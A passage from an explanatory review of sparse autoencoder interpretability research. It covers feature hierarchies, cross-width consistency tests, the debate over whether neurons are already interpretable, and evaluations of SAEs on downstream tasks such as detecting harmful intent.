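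A third theorem extends the result to parent and child features in a hierarchy, but it covers only when they fire and leaves their directions ambiguous. The theorem assumes that "dog" is sometimes stronger than "animal", which rules out the merged dictionary from the animal and dog example. When "dog" is stronger, the merged latent adds too much "animal", and the "animal" latent would need a negative activation to correct it, which an SAE doesn't allow. Whether real child features are often stronger than their parents is an empirical question.

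Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them with TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents. The activations came from gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector.

The first prediction was that many latents in a small SAE would reappear in every larger one. About 73% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger SAEs. For Nemotron, the share was 69%.

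They also predicted that SAEs trained on different data would share features common in both datasets. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave at most 15%.

The third test used known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. Average F1 was highest at one of the two largest widths for every level of the hierarchies, so the wide SAEs found general as well as specific features. The Gemini SAEs' best latent for "starts with a" shows how a general feature can disappear and return. The table gives its recall for three groups of words:

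| Number of latents | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At 2,048 latents, the SAE has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the direction of each includes part of "a". The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many latents per input (L0) as the largest ones, so too low an L0 may explain more of the problem than width does.

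The hierarchy test is the most convincing of the three because it uses labels. The other two measure agreement between SAEs, which a shared loss function can also produce. The comparison between the two embedding models is less encouraging, since only about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents matched across models at a correlation of 0.7. Peng and colleagues have not tested residual streams, where most of the SAEs in the known-feature tests operate.

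Peng and colleagues interpret similar evidence in the opposite way to Leask and colleagues. Leask and colleagues broke latents from larger SAEs into latents from smaller ones and concluded that the larger SAEs' latents were composite. Peng and colleagues broke directions from smaller SAEs into directions from their largest one, which they used as stand-ins for the true features. Both decompositions can be mathematically possible, so they cannot show which SAE has the basic units. Peng and colleagues also argue that correlated atomic features can produce curves and circles, and they recovered the structure of dates and colours from small sets of latents. Circles are therefore not decisive evidence against the view that features are single directions, although a test that scores latents one at a time would still miss the circles.

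### Is superposition the right premise?

SAEs are most useful if a network packs more features into a layer than it has neurons. But in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are. He concludes that researchers can study them directly, without training a second model to untangle them.

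His main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata thinks researchers mistook generalisation for arbitrary mixing. A well-known neuron in an early image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, but it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, so he describes it as a detector of pointed shapes. In a language model, a neuron that began by detecting "iy" later detected "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

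The last example also shows why the 90% is hard to interpret. Raters could disagree about whether "do it yourself" is an offshoot of the same job or a second job. Cammarata says the figure depends on such judgements and on how many weak activations one includes, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the IOI study, thinks the definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reported.

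Many readers compared the 90% with the result of a 2023 OpenAI project, started by Cammarata, that found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz objected on his blog, thezvi, that the two figures are not directly comparable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports a closer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning.

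Cammarata's colleagues then published more controlled tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, measured against random text. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well on this test, as they can on automated interpretability tests for SAEs. The researchers also removed neurons and put back strong activations simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could repair at best. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles.

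*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A model can therefore use a small share of its neurons and still use too many at once for anyone to follow. The post has not yet tested the 90% claim.

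Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's computation instead of what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" for both.

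All this evidence concerns neurons, and superposition is a separate question. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can have several roles without superposition, for instance if the features are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons. Even if each neuron had only one role, features could still overlap elsewhere. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons that write into a 768-dimensional residual stream, so their output directions must overlap. The IOI reference also doesn't depend on neurons, since it describes attention heads, where the supervised features have to overlap.

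The Goodfire claim matters more for SAEs trained on MLP activations. If it is right, those SAEs should have to beat the neurons with the same number of active units and the same kind of description. The "neurons" that beat SAE latents in *MIB* were dimensions of the residual stream, so that result doesn't support Cammarata's view.

### Judging SAEs by their usefulness

Makelov and colleagues admit that their tasks are somewhat contrived and follow templates. Unlike the names in an IOI prompt, a feature nobody has thought of may vary in degree or occur once in a million tokens. For open-ended tasks, they suggest starting with methods that automatically produce directions for many concepts. This would cover more features but give less evidence that the model uses each one.

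Many researchers prefer to ask whether SAEs help with practical tasks. In their announcement of SAEBench, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues recommend a range of metrics, especially performance on downstream tasks, because a model's internal features have no labels. They decline to combine the metrics into one number because the best SAE depends on the task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied this standard in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear probes. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

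*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), by Peng, Movva and others, argues that such results come from testing SAEs on the wrong task. It recommends using SAEs for discovery instead, such as helping a social scientist learn which properties of headlines attract readers.

A practical task can reveal failures that a test on three attributes would miss, but a low score doesn't identify the cause. In DeepMind's experiment, the SAE might have had no latent for harmful intent or split the concept over many latents, or the probe might have made better use of the labels. Testing against known features can distinguish these cases. An SAE with merged latents can also score well on a practical task if the task doesn't require distinguishing the features they combine.

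When researchers use an SAE for discovery, they can check whether the concepts they found are real, but they can't count the ones the SAE missed. They can measure misses by using known features and hiding them from the person doing the search. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They used synthetic datasets with reference hypotheses chosen in advance, and their SAE-based method recovered the hypotheses better than the alternatives they tried. This kind of test only covers concepts that the researchers thought to plant.
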